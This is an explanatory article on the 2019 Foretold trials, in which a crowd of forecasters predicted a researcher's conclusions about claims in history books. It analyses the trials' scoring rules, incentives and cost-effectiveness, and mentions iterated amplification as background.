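# Amplifying Generalist Research via Forecasting: The Foretold Experiments

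## Predicting what a careful researcher will conclude

In 2019 Jacob Lagerros, Ozzie Gooen, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, Nuño Sempere and several colleagues tested whether a crowd of forecasters could predict the conclusions that one trusted researcher would reach after slower work. Van Nostrand was the researcher, the claims came from history books, and the forecasters worked on a website called Foretold. The team published the results of three trials that December on the discussion forum LessWrong, in *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* and *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. The first two trials were smaller and went poorly. In the third, the average forecast of 19 people came far closer to Van Nostrand's eventual judgments than her own three-minute guesses had, but the forecasters supplied a little under three quarters as much information per unit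 of cost as she did.

The experiments concern generalist research, which means judging and combining claims from many fields without specialist knowledge of them. A grantmaker needs this skill to choose between proposals in unrelated subjects. The team came from circles around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In surveys in 2018 and 2019, the movement's organisations expected generalist research to be among the skills they would most need over the following five years. Both ability and trust are scarce. Anyone who relies on a verdict about an unfamiliar field has to trust the person giving it, and readers trusted Van Nostrand because they had followed her work, including more than ten public posts on the accuracy of books and papers. An equally able newcomer has no such record, so hiring more people does not quickly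 fix the shortage.

Van Nostrand had built that record on what she called epistemic spot checks. As she explains in *What Comes After Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019), readers want to know whether a book is right before memorising any of it, but if they already knew which claims were true, they wouldn't need the book. So she checks a few claims and assumes they are representative of the rest. Some checks take seconds, such as searching for the emperor Valerian's name to confirm that he spent his last years as a Persian prisoner. It took longer to settle the claim that nobody exceeded the size of Roman ships until the 15th century, though it looks just as simple and a web search appears to confirm it. She had also come to find the checks too blunt, because they pushed her to trust or distrust a whole book, and to favour the claims she could prove over the claims that mattered. Doing better would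 take more of her own time for each book.

### Gooen's scheme

A year before the trials, *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018) described a way to make better use of such a person's time. In its example, a reviewer called Samantha scores research papers from 1 to 10. Her reviews are thorough and many people trust them, but she can't review every paper. So other people spend a month predicting her scores for 100 papers, giving a probability for each possible score. Samantha then reviews ten of the papers, chosen at random. Readers have only the forecasts for the other ninety, but they can compare forecasts with scores for the ten she reviewed. After several rounds, they can tell how far to trust the forecasters and whose predictions deserve more weight.

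The forecasters are predicting Samantha's judgments, and only indirectly the quality of the papers. If she undervalues a certain kind of work, a good forecaster will undervalue it too. Gooen regarded ordinary forecasting sites as a simple case of this, in which the judge does something trivial like looking up a country's GDP on Wikipedia and the forecasters only provide the answer earlier. With a judge like Samantha, they have to anticipate complicated reasoning.

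Gooen separated two benefits. "Scaling" means that forecasters cover many more items than the judge could, and cover them sooner. "Amplification" means that the judge works faster or better, for instance because forecasters learn which arguments and data she cares about and write them up for her. But forecasters who are trying to persuade her may also bias her. Gooen expected scaling to matter much more, especially early on. In the 2019 posts, "amplification" refers to the whole method, including what Gooen had called scaling. When a commenter questioned the word, Gooen admitted to being unsure what the right one was.

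### Why the judge picks at random

Van Nostrand spent about 45 minutes on each claim in the last trial. At that rate, judging a hundred claims would take her 75 hours. Judging only ten would take seven and a half hours, even if the list grew to a thousand. The saving depends on the forecasters not knowing which ten she will judge. They submit their forecasts before she picks, so they have to treat every claim as if she might judge it.

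The judge could instead choose the claims herself, going straight to the forecasts that look most doubtful. Gooen thought this might use her time better, but forecasters would then put their effort into whatever they expected her to pick. Random choice also lets the judge examine each claim more thoroughly. In Gooen's illustration, a reviewer who usually gives a paper four hours might give forty to each one selected. If she selects one in ten, a hundred papers still take her 400 hours.

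Forecasters who know that most of their work will never be judged need a larger reward for the part that is. *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards*, a note from the research nonprofit Ought, gives a rule for setting that reward. It covers small contributions, such as edits to a Wikipedia page, when checking an edit can cost more than the edit is worth. The payer evaluates each contribution with probability ε, pays r/ε if an evaluated contribution is worth r, and pays nothing for contributions that aren't evaluated. The expected payment is ε × r/ε, which equals r however small ε gets.

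If it takes an expected $5 to make one forecaster think properly about one claim, the sums come out like this:

| Claims forecast | Claims judged | Judge's hours | Reward per judged claim | Prize money per forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 | $5 | $50 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.5 | $50 | $500 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7.5 | $500 | $5,000 |

As the list grows, the judge's hours stay the same but the prize money grows in proportion. Lagerros, Gooen and colleagues acknowledged in *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* that the bottleneck moves from a few researchers to prize money and competent forecasters. Payment for each claim also becomes riskier. Under Ought's rule, the standard deviation of the payment for a single contribution is r√((1−ε)/ε), which is three times r when the payer checks one in ten and about ten times r at one in a hundred. People dislike that kind of risk,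 though someone who forecasts the whole list is less exposed to it, because the judge is sure to reach some of their work.

Almost none of this was put into practice in 2019. In the largest trial, Van Nostrand judged eight of the ten claims that could be selected.

### Where the idea came from

The note from Ought credits its view of randomised evaluation to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. By 2016 Christiano and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had each suggested something similar for online forums. Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, compared the two proposals. In both, trusted moderators read only a small share of the comments, and a less labour-intensive method predicts what they would have decided about the rest. Buterin's version used bets, and Christiano's used machine learning,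 mainly on readers' votes. When a commenter on Dai's post objected that any solution would need far more checking by trusted evaluators, Christiano replied that there was probably no theoretical minimum to how often the moderators must step in. They still have to step in sometimes, because otherwise nobody could learn how they think and no money would pass from bad predictors to good ones.

The word "amplification" comes from Christiano's work on training AI. Some tasks, such as designing a transit system, are too large for a person to do or even to judge, which makes it hard to train an AI on them. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed building up from small tasks that people can handle. A person splits a task into pieces, an AI that can already do such pieces solves them, and the person helps put the answers together.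 The AI then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which lets it help with larger tasks, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the first tests, on five toy problems such as finding the shortest path through a network, with an algorithm standing in for the person.

The 2019 trials match Christiano's amplification scheme less closely than the shared name suggests. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, amplification is a person working with many copies of the AI, and distillation is training a fast system to imitate the slow result. In these terms, the forecasters on Foretold were mostly doing distillation, since they gave quick imitations of a slow judgment. They amplified Van Nostrand only to the extent that their notes helped her research. The trials also did not repeat the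 two steps in a cycle. The team said that these ideas had inspired the work but that its own aim was practical and short-term.

Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes a closer precursor. A slow judgment is one that takes research, such as deciding whether a politician's statement is true. If each takes five hours, it is impractical to collect the thousands of examples that machine learning needs. The plan was to gather many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then train a program to predict the slow ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people for *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. Some questions were back-of-the-envelope comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and others were political statements to check online. For each political statement, participants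 gave a probability after 30 seconds, then had 90 more seconds and another six minutes to revise it.

The results disappointed Evans and colleagues. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had expected, and the differences between people were hard to tell from noise. In any scheme of this kind, forecasters have little to add if the judge's careful answer is nearly the same as the quick one, because the judge's own first guess will do. The gap between Van Nostrand's 45 minutes and a three-minute guess was wider than any in the earlier data. In the 2019 posts, Owain Evans, the first author, is among those thanked for discussions.

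The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar design independently. *How To Fund Prestige Science*, which by Gooen's account appeared a day after Gooen's post, proposes letting people trade on how highly future historians will rank today's scientific papers. Each paper would have a small chance of being selected in, say, 30 years. Historians would study the selected papers' influence and rank them against their contemporaries, and bets on the other papers would pay nothing. Meanwhile, the market price would serve as the best current estimate of a paper's standing. Hanson also proposed that later historians judge these historians, with markets on the later verdicts too.

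### Foretold, and forecasting someone else's credence

Gooen doubted that prediction markets would suit the job. A scheme like Samantha's might need forecasts on thousands of questions, and Gooen had not seen anyone subsidise markets well for even a few dozen. Simply asking people for their probabilities seemed cheaper, and Foretold works that way. Gooen built it, with Lagerros helping on product and scoring design, and its code is open source. Users can set up private communities for their own questions, and bots can forecast through a programming interface and receive their own scores. Everyone in a community sees everyone else's forecasts, whereas Metaculus, a larger forecasting site, hid them at the time. This lets later forecasters build on earlier work or just copy it. Participants so often copied the current average and edited it slightly that the team added a shorthand for doing so.

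By the time Gooen opened a test version to LessWrong readers, the project had raised $90,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, and spent about $25,000 of it, mostly on programming and design. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) list of grants includes $70,000 for Gooen and $27,000 for a "Jacob L.", both for forecasting infrastructure.

Foretold let forecasters submit a whole probability distribution, of any shape. Most forecasting tools of the time accepted only a single probability or a fairly simple curve, and the team thought little was known about how well people forecast with full distributions. For a question about a quantity, such as the average French wage as a percentage of the British one, the forecaster draws a curve over the possible percentages. Most of the claims, though, were true or false to some degree of confidence, and for these the curve needs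 more explanation.

One claim in the last trial was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe. A forecaster draws a probability curve, from 0% to 100%, over the credences (degrees of belief) that Van Nostrand might hold in the claim after her research. A forecaster who thinks the evidence will probably persuade her, but that she may find something awkward about British courts, draws a large hump around 75% and a small one around 25%. If the large hump holds 70% of the probability, the average of the curve is 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 25, or 60%, though the forecaster hardly expects her to end up there. A single number would not show this, nor would it distinguish a forecaster who is confident that she will finish undecided, and draws a narrow spike at 50%, from one who has no idea where she will finish, and draws a flat line.

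The forecaster's own opinion of the claim matters only indirectly. Someone convinced that it is false should still put most of their probability on high credences if they expect Van Nostrand to believe it. After 45 minutes of reading, she might lean towards 70% but suspect that ten more hours would change her estimate, so her answer was a probability distribution over the credences she thought she might hold by then. To score well, forecasters had to predict both which way she would lean and how unsure she would be.

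## How the three 2019 trials were run

### Two books about Rome

Van Nostrand and the team began with two books on the collapse of the western Roman Empire. Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* attributes the collapse to climate change and infectious disease, while Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome* treats it as mainly military. For each book, she turned claims into questions on Foretold. Several people predicted her answers, and she then researched some of the questions. She published her answers in August and October 2019. She worked on the books close together but spaced out the posts to get the experiment more publicity.

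Vague wording caused trouble straight away. One question in the August trial was whether disease burden in Roman cities was very high even in the empire's successful periods. Van Nostrand expected to settle it in two minutes, but the question didn't define "very high" or specify whether diseases of malnutrition counted, and the mortality estimates she found were too imprecise to give a clear answer despite the ambiguity. She answered 60% to 90%, partly because she was unsure what the question meant, so forecasters had to guess how she would read it as well as what she would find. She had varied how specific the questions were to learn how much ambiguity the method could tolerate, and concluded that she had used too much.

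She also misread a claim. Harper wrote that Rome's population grew mainly through high fertility, not falling mortality. Her question said that growth came from falling death rates, and she gave that a probability of 80% to 100%. She had misread the passage at least twice and noticed only when writing up the results. In her view, the two statements aren't quite opposites, because hers concerns changes within Roman history and Harper's concerns the overall level. The mistake didn't invalidate the forecasting, since everyone was answering the same question, but her answer no longer tested what the book said, and even a perfect forecast of it would not have exposed the mistake.

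The claim about Roman ships misled three forecasters who searched the web for it. It also misled Van Nostrand until she thought, at the last moment, to check Chinese ships, which became larger than Roman ones about a century before European ships did. Her final answer was 0% to 10%. To predict it, a forecaster needed to know something about medieval China or suspect that Van Nostrand did.

In the second trial she spent 10 to 45 minutes on each question and answered with the same kind of distribution as in the main trial. For the claim that the emperor Valerian died a Persian captive, she gave a curve with a median of 96% and a tail of lower values, in case the story was a lie spread at the time. The claim that cheap, mass-produced goods had disappeared from Britain by 600 AD was much harder to judge, because it rested on Ward-Perkins's own research into pottery. She put 95% to 99% on a massive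 decline in pottery, then allowed for the chance that other goods had not declined with it and the chance that the evidence was misleading. Her answer was 64% to 93%, although the three ranges she multiplied (95–99%, 85–95% and 80–95%) give about 65% to 89%.

Van Nostrand also published the crowd's forecasts for five claims in *The Fall of Rome* that she had not checked, which is the kind of forecast the scheme is meant to supply. The crowd expected her to assign a probability of 30% to 64% to the claim that Roman pottery before 400 AD was uniform and of high quality, and 32% to 94% to the claim that new coins almost stopped reaching Britain in the early fifth century. She warned readers that the predictions had not been very accurate so far, and that whether they were better than nothing depended on how one weighted the questions. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*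 describes the aggregates from both Roman trials as quite poor at predicting her judgments. Forecasters had put in only about a tenth of the effort they later gave the main trial, so too little work could explain the failure as easily as a weak method.

Both books passed their checks almost without fault, which puzzled her because their explanations conflict. The word "plague" appears 651 times in Harper's book and six times in Ward-Perkins's, mostly where he dismisses it as a cause. Each author could be right about nearly every fact and still leave out the facts that supported the other's explanation.

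She went back to Harper's book about two months later, and described the result in *Epistemic (Spot Check?)*. This time she asked how Harper knew each thing, and compared the evidence across sources. The reading and checking took 17 hours, compared with fewer than ten the first time. Harper dates Rome's favourable climate to between 200 BC and 150 AD, but some of the book's own evidence suggests the good conditions lasted much longer. For example, ice cores indicate stable solar activity until 690 AD, well after the western empire fell. Harper also infers from defects in tooth enamel that Romans suffered more disease than medieval peasants. Martin Bernstorff, a medical student who helped her, found it equally plausible that the peasants got more calcium.

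Van Nostrand still liked the book but trusted it much less, and thought it compared less well with *The Fall of Rome* than before. Forecasters who correctly predicted her first verdict would have predicted a judgment that another day or two of work could change.

### The main trial, step by step

For the third trial, Van Nostrand chose ten claims from David Landes's *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of technology and industry in western Europe since 1750. She added an eleventh about how reliable the book was overall. The team chose the industrial revolution because lessons from a period of such rapid change might apply to future ones.

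She rated each claim from 1 to 10 for its importance to the book's thesis. The team weighted the forecasters' rewards by these ratings to see whether people would work harder on the more important claims. She then spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate, which the team called her prior.

The forecasters had a few weeks, until 27 October, and could spend as long as they liked. They predicted the distribution she would give after about 45 minutes of research, and wrote comments explaining their reasoning. The team called these 19 people "network-adjacent" because it had recruited them through a forecasting mailing list, effective altruism events and other forecasting platforms. The team said some were as good as the top performers in forecasting tournaments, while others had little forecasting experience but were comfortable with numbers.

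After forecasting closed, Van Nostrand numbered the ten claims in a document and used Google's random number generator to pick eight. (For a larger trial, the team suggested a public source of random numbers, so that outsiders could check the draw.) She had six hours for the eight claims, an average of 45 minutes each, but she moved on quickly when an answer became obvious and used the remaining time on other claims.

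The team wanted Van Nostrand to benefit from the forecasters' research without learning what they expected her to conclude. So before she began, it gave her a list of their sources and arguments with the predictions and opinions removed. For example, one forecaster commented that the claim that Britain's legal climate favoured industrialisation was more likely true than not. The forecaster argued that the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed the monarch and gentry and strengthened the merchants, which probably made government friendlier to trade, but said that a point about haggling was hard to judge. Van Nostrand saw only the part about the two upheavals and their effect on who held power.

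After she had her eight answers, the team showed her every forecast and the full comments and let her revise, but she changed none of them.

She then checked her own work. She drew two of the eight claims at random and researched each for another three hours to test whether more evidence would change her estimates. For the other six, she waited a week, reread her notes and gave new distributions without doing more research, to test whether she would reach the same numbers from the same evidence. The team judged her highly consistent. But even the longer checks brought her to only about four hours on a claim, and her distributions were supposed to describe what she would believe after ten more hours.

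### What forecasters earned

Each network-adjacent forecaster received a base sum for taking part, plus a larger bonus proportional to how far their forecasts beat the aggregate (the average of everyone's distributions) at predicting Van Nostrand's distributions. The announcement offered prizes of up to $65 per question. After seeing the results, the team doubled the payments because the scoring had been too harsh. The increase was fairer to the forecasters but came too late to affect their work. Money may not have motivated them much anyway, since the team found that they cared first about which questions were interesting and second about which would pay more.

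After the original trial, the team added a comparison group it had not planned, running a slightly modified version with workers from Positly, an online platform for small paid jobs such as surveys. The workers had no forecasting experience that the team knew of, so it simplified their pay to about $15 an hour, plus a $35 bonus for the top three. They didn't know that Van Nostrand had written the claims and would judge them, which made it harder to predict her particular judgments. None of them drew curves with several humps or other custom shapes, perhaps because their pay left little time to learn how.

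A bonus for the top three also rewards something slightly different from accuracy. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a later post on larger tournaments, explains that trying to finish among the winners differs from trying to forecast well, especially when there are few questions. A bold guess gives a forecaster some chance of coming top, and if it fails, finishing last pays the same as finishing fourth. The two groups therefore differed in information, incentives and experience, and comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

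### Why the scoring discouraged sharing

The score was a version of the logarithmic rule. It is easiest to follow for a plain yes/no question, where a forecaster's points are the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus the logarithm of the probability the aggregate gave it. In base 2, this is

points = log₂(forecaster's probability ÷ aggregate's probability).

Suppose the aggregate stands at 50% and a forecaster has found evidence that justifies 80%. If the answer is yes, the forecaster scores log₂(0.8/0.5), or +0.68. If the answer is no, the forecaster scores log₂(0.2/0.5), or −1.32, because they gave "no" a 20% chance and the aggregate gave it 50%. If 80% is the correct probability, the forecaster scores +0.28 on average.

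Now suppose that the forecaster first posts the evidence as a comment, and the others move the aggregate to 75%. The forecast is as good as before, but almost all of the reward has gone:

| Aggregate | Points if yes | Points if no | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, evidence kept private | +0.68 | −1.32 | +0.28 |
| 75%, evidence shared | +0.09 | −0.32 | +0.01 |

The same goes for any other help, such as pointing out a rival's obvious mistake. In *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the team worried that this rule would be awkward for groups who normally cooperate, such as colleagues at a company. It would also waste effort, because each forecaster would have to work out the same things alone. Some duplication guards against error, but the team thought the rule produced far too much.

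Several forecasters still wrote detailed comments. They explained their own reasoning but didn't discuss one another's, and the team wondered whether they wrote the comments because they knew Van Nostrand would read them. The team considered several ways to reward comments directly. One was to show a comment to a random half of the forecasters and reward its author according to how much better that half predicted. Another was to release comments one at a time and measure how much each improved the aggregate forecast. Sempere later worked on a scoring rule meant to reward collaboration.

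The arithmetic may also help explain why the payments seemed harsh. When the aggregate is a simple average, forecasters as a group can't beat it. If one person forecasts 80% and another 40%, the average is 60%. If the answer is yes, they score +0.42 and −0.58, and if it is no, they score −1 and +0.58, so their total is negative either way. Because the logarithm is concave, this holds for any number of forecasters unless they all agree. This bonus alone would pay the group nothing or less in total, so the base sum is essential.

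### The equivalent prediction market

In the comments on the post, Lagerros pointed out that a small change would turn this scheme into a prediction market. The organiser would pay each forecaster according to how much their forecast's score improved on that of the previous forecast, instead of comparing each forecast with the aggregate. This is equivalent to a market in which everyone trades with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell at prices set by a formula.

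The market maker sells shares in each possible answer, and a share pays $1 if that answer turns out to be right. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, give the formula that matches the logarithmic score, which is due to Hanson. If traders hold q₁ shares in the first answer, q₂ in the second and so on, the total they have paid is given by

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …),

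where b is a constant that sets the size of the stakes. A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The price of a share in answer i is the rate at which C rises as traders buy more of it, which works out as e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum inside the brackets. These prices always add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

Taking the logarithm of the price pᵢ gives b ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C. When answer i is right, a trader's profit is the number of i shares they bought minus the rise in C. That equals the change in qᵢ − C, and so the change in b ln pᵢ, which is the improvement in the logarithmic score.

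If b is 100/ln 2, or about 144, one point in base 2 is worth $100. Suppose the market opens at 50% and a trader who believes the probability is 80% buys yes shares until the price reaches 80%. This takes 200 shares and costs $132.19. If the answer is yes, the shares pay $200, for a profit of $67.81. If it is no, the trader loses the $132.19. These amounts are the earlier example's +0.68 and −1.32 converted to dollars.

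Paying this way caps the organiser's cost. Each forecaster in effect pays off the one before, so the organiser pays only for the improvement from the opening forecast to the final one. Chen and Pennock show that if the market opens with all possible answers equally likely, the organiser can lose at most b times the logarithm of the number of answers. That is $100 in the example, however many people trade. The incentive to share also changes a little. Traders who have already improved the forecast keep the credit for that improvement even if they then publish their evidence, though they still have a reason to stay silent until they have traded.

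The 2019 trial paid forecasters for beating the aggregate, so the equivalence applies to a rule similar to the trial's, but not to the exact one it used. The equivalence also depends on traders paying for their losses, and several commenters doubted that the forecasters did.

### Objections to the incentives

One commenter argued that a forecaster who can't lose money should make only extreme predictions, which sometimes pay well and otherwise cost nothing. Gooen replied that the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, someone who believes 80% but reports 95% cuts their expected points from 0.28 to 0.08, because they lose many more points when they are wrong.

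But this protection depends on negative scores counting. If the organiser pays for positive scores and ignores negative ones, the honest 80% forecast averages 0.54 points and a claim of 100% averages 0.80, so the commenter's strategy works. Subtracting negative scores from a forecaster's other winnings would restore the penalty, but only until those winnings ran out.

The same commenter pointed out that someone could register a fake second account, enter terrible forecasts to drag the average down, and collect a larger bonus on the first. Gooen said the team had trusted its participants and seen no obvious fakes. A larger system could make new users build up a record before they earned anything. The market version resists the trick better if losers pay. If one account moves the price from 50% down to 10% and the other moves it up to 80%, their combined profit is the same as for a single move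 from 50% to 80%.

A second commenter worried that open platforms pay people just to sign up unless organisers can take money from those who predict badly. Even in a fixed group, people who expect to earn money from a random answer will answer questions they know nothing about, which adds noise. The logarithmic score also caps what a forecaster can win, so careful work might earn little more than a random answer. Gooen accepted much of this, and thought that a proper scoring rule gets one part of the incentives right in a simplified model but leaves out other things people care about, such as their online reputation. The fixed fee worked in 2019 because the team could choose participants and exclude people from future rounds. Opening the system to everyone would be harder, especially with larger prizes. Gooen added that the people who won the most had generally submitted thoughtful distributions,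 and that scoring had not seemed to be a major bottleneck.

Another objection was that traders in a prediction market can bet more when they are more confident, while forecasters on Foretold could only submit a more extreme forecast. This difference is smaller than it looks, because a larger bet with Hanson's market maker also pushes the price further. The team was considering weights that would let people stake more on some predictions, but feared the extra complexity would put users off. Participants already had to understand the scoring rule, the random draw and the idea of forecasting someone else's distribution, and the team saw this complexity as one of the main obstacles to wider use.

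## How accurate the forecasts were and what they cost

In the main trial, the 19 network-adjacent forecasters predicted Van Nostrand's answers well. The average of their final distributions had a log score of about −0.5, where 0 is perfect. Her three-minute priors scored about −4, and the crowdworkers' average was hardly any better.

*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* compares a score of −0.5 to being 70% confident of something and being right, and a score of −4 to giving something about a 5% chance and then seeing it happen. These comparisons fit base-2 logarithms, in which 70% scores −0.51 and 5% scores −4.3. Lagerros wrote in a comment that the trial used natural logarithms, but in those −0.5 would correspond to 61% and −4 to less than 2%. The ranking is the same in either base. In base 2, a gap of 3.5 points means the forecasters typically gave her eventual answers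 about 11 times as much probability as her priors had.

The team warned that the comparison with yes/no questions is rough, because the forecasts and the answers were both curves. One standard way to score a forecast curve against an answer curve is to average log₂(forecast's probability ÷ answer's probability) over the answer's curve, which gives 0 only if the two are identical. Suppose Van Nostrand's answer covers 60% to 80% evenly. A forecast that covers 50% to 90% evenly has half its probability inside her range, so it scores −1. A flat line from 0% to 100%, which is equivalent to having no opinion, has a fifth of its probability there and scores −2.3. A flat line would score as low as −4 only if her answer were about six percentage points wide, so her priors may have done worse than having no opinion.

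The network-adjacent forecasters beat the crowdworkers on every claim. Both groups found the same claims hard, and ranking the claims by score gives the same order for each group. The team saw no link between how hard a claim was to predict and how important Van Nostrand had rated it.

### What the forecasts were worth

The team also compared the forecasts with simply asking Van Nostrand. It expressed the forecasters' information gain and cost as shares of hers, then divided the gain by the cost.

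To measure the gain, the team assumed that the researcher was an unbiased judge and took the mean of her final curve as the right answer. It then compared how much probability her prior, her final curve and the forecasters' aggregate had put on that answer. In an invented example, the right answer is 70%, and the percentage point around it holds 0.25% of the probability in her prior, 4% in her final curve and 2.8% in the aggregate. Her research gained log₂(4/0.25), or 4 points. The forecasters gained log₂(2.8/0.25), or about 3.5 points, which is 87% of her gain. In the actual trial, the team also weighted each claim by its importance.

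The real figures were close to this. The forecasters cost 120% as much as Van Nostrand, and *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* gives the benefit/cost ratio as 73% in one place and 72% in another. These figures imply that the forecasters' gain was about 87% of hers. The average log scores give nearly the same result, since going from −4 to −0.5 covers 87.5% of the distance to a perfect score.

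The cost figure is harder to reconstruct. The team based it on a survey of participants after the trial, and tried to include both the value of their time and the wider altruistic value of what they might otherwise have done with it. The team assumed that forecasters spent an average of 30 minutes on a claim, with a 90% range of 10 to 70 minutes. If all 19 had worked on a claim, that would be nine and a half hours, almost 13 times Van Nostrand's 45 minutes. The estimated cost was only 120% of hers, so either the team valued an hour of a forecaster's time at about a tenth of an hour of hers, or far fewer than 19 people worked on a typical claim.

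The estimate leaves out the time the team spent designing and organising the trial, which makes the forecasts look cheaper than they were. It also leaves out any time the forecasters' notes saved Van Nostrand, which may matter just as much in the other direction. She reported informally that the notes saved her between nothing and an hour per claim, but she didn't keep the records needed to work out an average. If they saved 17 minutes on a typical claim, she would have needed 62 minutes without them. The forecasters' cost would then fall to about 87% of hers, and the ratio would reach 1.

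The ratio would also reach 1 with an evaluator whose time cost a little under 40% more, if the forecasters did equally well. Gooen similarly said in the comments that Van Nostrand's time was fairly inexpensive compared with that of other people the team might want to use. Gooen didn't consider the trial's cost-effectiveness crucial, and the team hadn't designed the trial to measure it. A ratio below 1 can also be acceptable if the evaluator has no more time available, because forecasters can work on many claims at once.

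### How the crowdworkers' value came out negative

The crowdworkers' average log score was slightly better than the priors', yet the team calculated that their forecasts had negative value. The two results can both be right, because the log score compares whole curves and the value calculation looks only at the mean of Van Nostrand's answer. In this invented case, the mean is 70%:

| Credence in the claim | Her answer | Her prior | Crowdworkers' average |
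|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 0% | 1% | 40% |
| 40–60% | 25% | 1% | 20% |
| 60–80% | 50% | 97% | 20% |
| 80–100% | 25% | 1% | 20% |

The crowdworkers' vague average scores better than the prior over the whole curve (−0.8 against −1.8), even though it has only 20% of its probability in the range that contains the mean and the prior has 97%. The prior scores worse because it gives almost no probability to two ranges that hold half of her answer. The team thought something like this had happened, though it wasn't certain. The crowdworkers were worse than the priors at locating the mean, but averaging their curves probably added some useful uncertainty.

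"Negative value" means that readers would have been worse off if they had replaced the priors with the crowdworkers' forecasts. If they were free to ignore the forecasts, they would have lost only the money spent on them. One commenter asked whether reliably wrong forecasts could be used in reverse, and the reply was that this might work, but only barely.

### The first two forecasts

Most of the network-adjacent group's improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. The team measured each forecast's contribution as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, so moving the aggregate's score from −2 to −1 counts as much as moving it from −4 to −2. This measure favors later forecasts, but they still added little. The crowdworkers never reliably improved on the priors.

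The team offered three possible explanations and tested none of them. One is that the first person to forecast on most claims was also one of the best in the trial. Another is that later forecasters, who could see the current aggregate and everyone's earlier forecasts, may have stayed too close to them. The third is that most of the benefit may have come from added uncertainty, since averaging two or three curves that disagree produces a wider curve, and adding more curves hardly widens it further.

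If two forecasters are enough, the method could be much cheaper. Two of the 19 forecasters would cost about 13% as much as Van Nostrand, and even half of the measured gain would give a benefit/cost ratio above 3. If only six people worked on a typical claim, the ratio would still be about 1.1. But an organiser would have to know which two to ask. If the early forecasts did well because one talented person made them, two people chosen at random might do much worse.

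The explanation about uncertainty matters most, because Van Nostrand could have widened her priors without hiring forecasters, by averaging each one with a flat distribution. The mixture keeps at least half of the prior's probability everywhere, so it can never score more than one point worse than the prior, and it can score far better when the prior is wrong. Against an answer that covers 20 percentage points evenly, the mixture can't score below −3.3, however wrong the prior was. The team found that averaging with a flat distribution would have improved the predictions too, which suggests that the forecasters were also overconfident.

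If Van Nostrand's priors were too narrow, part of the 87% came from comparing the forecasters with an unnecessarily poor starting point. The table shows how their share of the possible gain would change if widened priors had scored better, using average log scores as a rough substitute for the team's measure:

| Score of the widened priors | Forecasters' share of the possible gain | Benefit/cost ratio |
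|---|---|---|
| −4 (no better) | 87.5% | 0.73 |
| −2 | 75% | 0.63 |
| −1 | 50% | 0.42 |

Widening probably accounts for a good part of the improvement over the priors, but it can't account for all of it. The rest probably came from what the forecasters knew. A flat forecast scores −0.5 only if the answer is spread evenly over about 71 of the 100 percentage points, and Van Nostrand's answers were probably not that vague. To average −0.5, the forecasters must usually have known roughly where she would end up. The crowdworkers' averages also added uncertainty, and they still scored about −4. The trial's data is public, so anyone could test this by widening the priors by a fixed rule and scoring them again.

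### How much weight the result can bear

The team called the trial an "exploration" rather than an experiment with a rigorous method and a single hypothesis. They tried several ideas at once and made some decisions along the way, which let them move quickly but made it easier to find a pattern by chance. To counter this, they published all the data and tried to identify which decisions they had made after seeing results. They tentatively regarded the trial as an existence proof, showing that amplification of generalist research is possible.

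The two failed trials on Rome don't refute the existence proof, because it needs only one good case. But that case has to be sound, and with only eight claims from one book, luck could have affected the result a lot. One terrible score can dominate an average of eight. For example, seven scores of −2 and one of −18 average −4. Much of the gap between the priors and the forecasts could therefore come from one or two claims on which Van Nostrand's first guess was confidently wrong.

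The network-adjacent forecasters were probably more accurate than the other group. They scored better on all eight claims, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the groups were equally good and the claims were independent. The claims weren't independent, because the same people forecast all of them, so the result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. The 95% confidence intervals around the two groups' average scores overlapped for 80–90% of the trial, but some overlap was inevitable because both averages started from Van Nostrand's priors. The intervals also make the comparison look less certain than it is. Much of the variation within each group comes from some claims being harder than others, and since both groups answered the same claims, this largely cancels out when the groups are compared claim by claim.

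The cause of the difference between the two groups is much less clear, because the team treated them so differently. The crowdworkers also had a disadvantage that better pay and fuller information would not have fixed, because Van Nostrand had read the network-adjacent forecasters' sources before giving her answers, and presumably none of the crowdworkers' sources. The main result doesn't depend on this comparison, since it comes from comparing the network-adjacent forecasts with her priors.

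A more serious problem for that result is that she read the forecasters' evidence. If several forecasters find the same persuasive article, predict that she will believe the claim, and then pass her the article, they have helped make their forecast come true. Removing their opinions from the notes kept her from copying their numbers, but the notes could still lead her towards the evidence they had found and away from evidence they had missed. She changed none of her answers when she later saw the full forecasts, which suggests that the numbers themselves had little influence on her, but doesn't show what she would have concluded without the notes. The team proposed testing this on questions with known answers, without showing her the comments.

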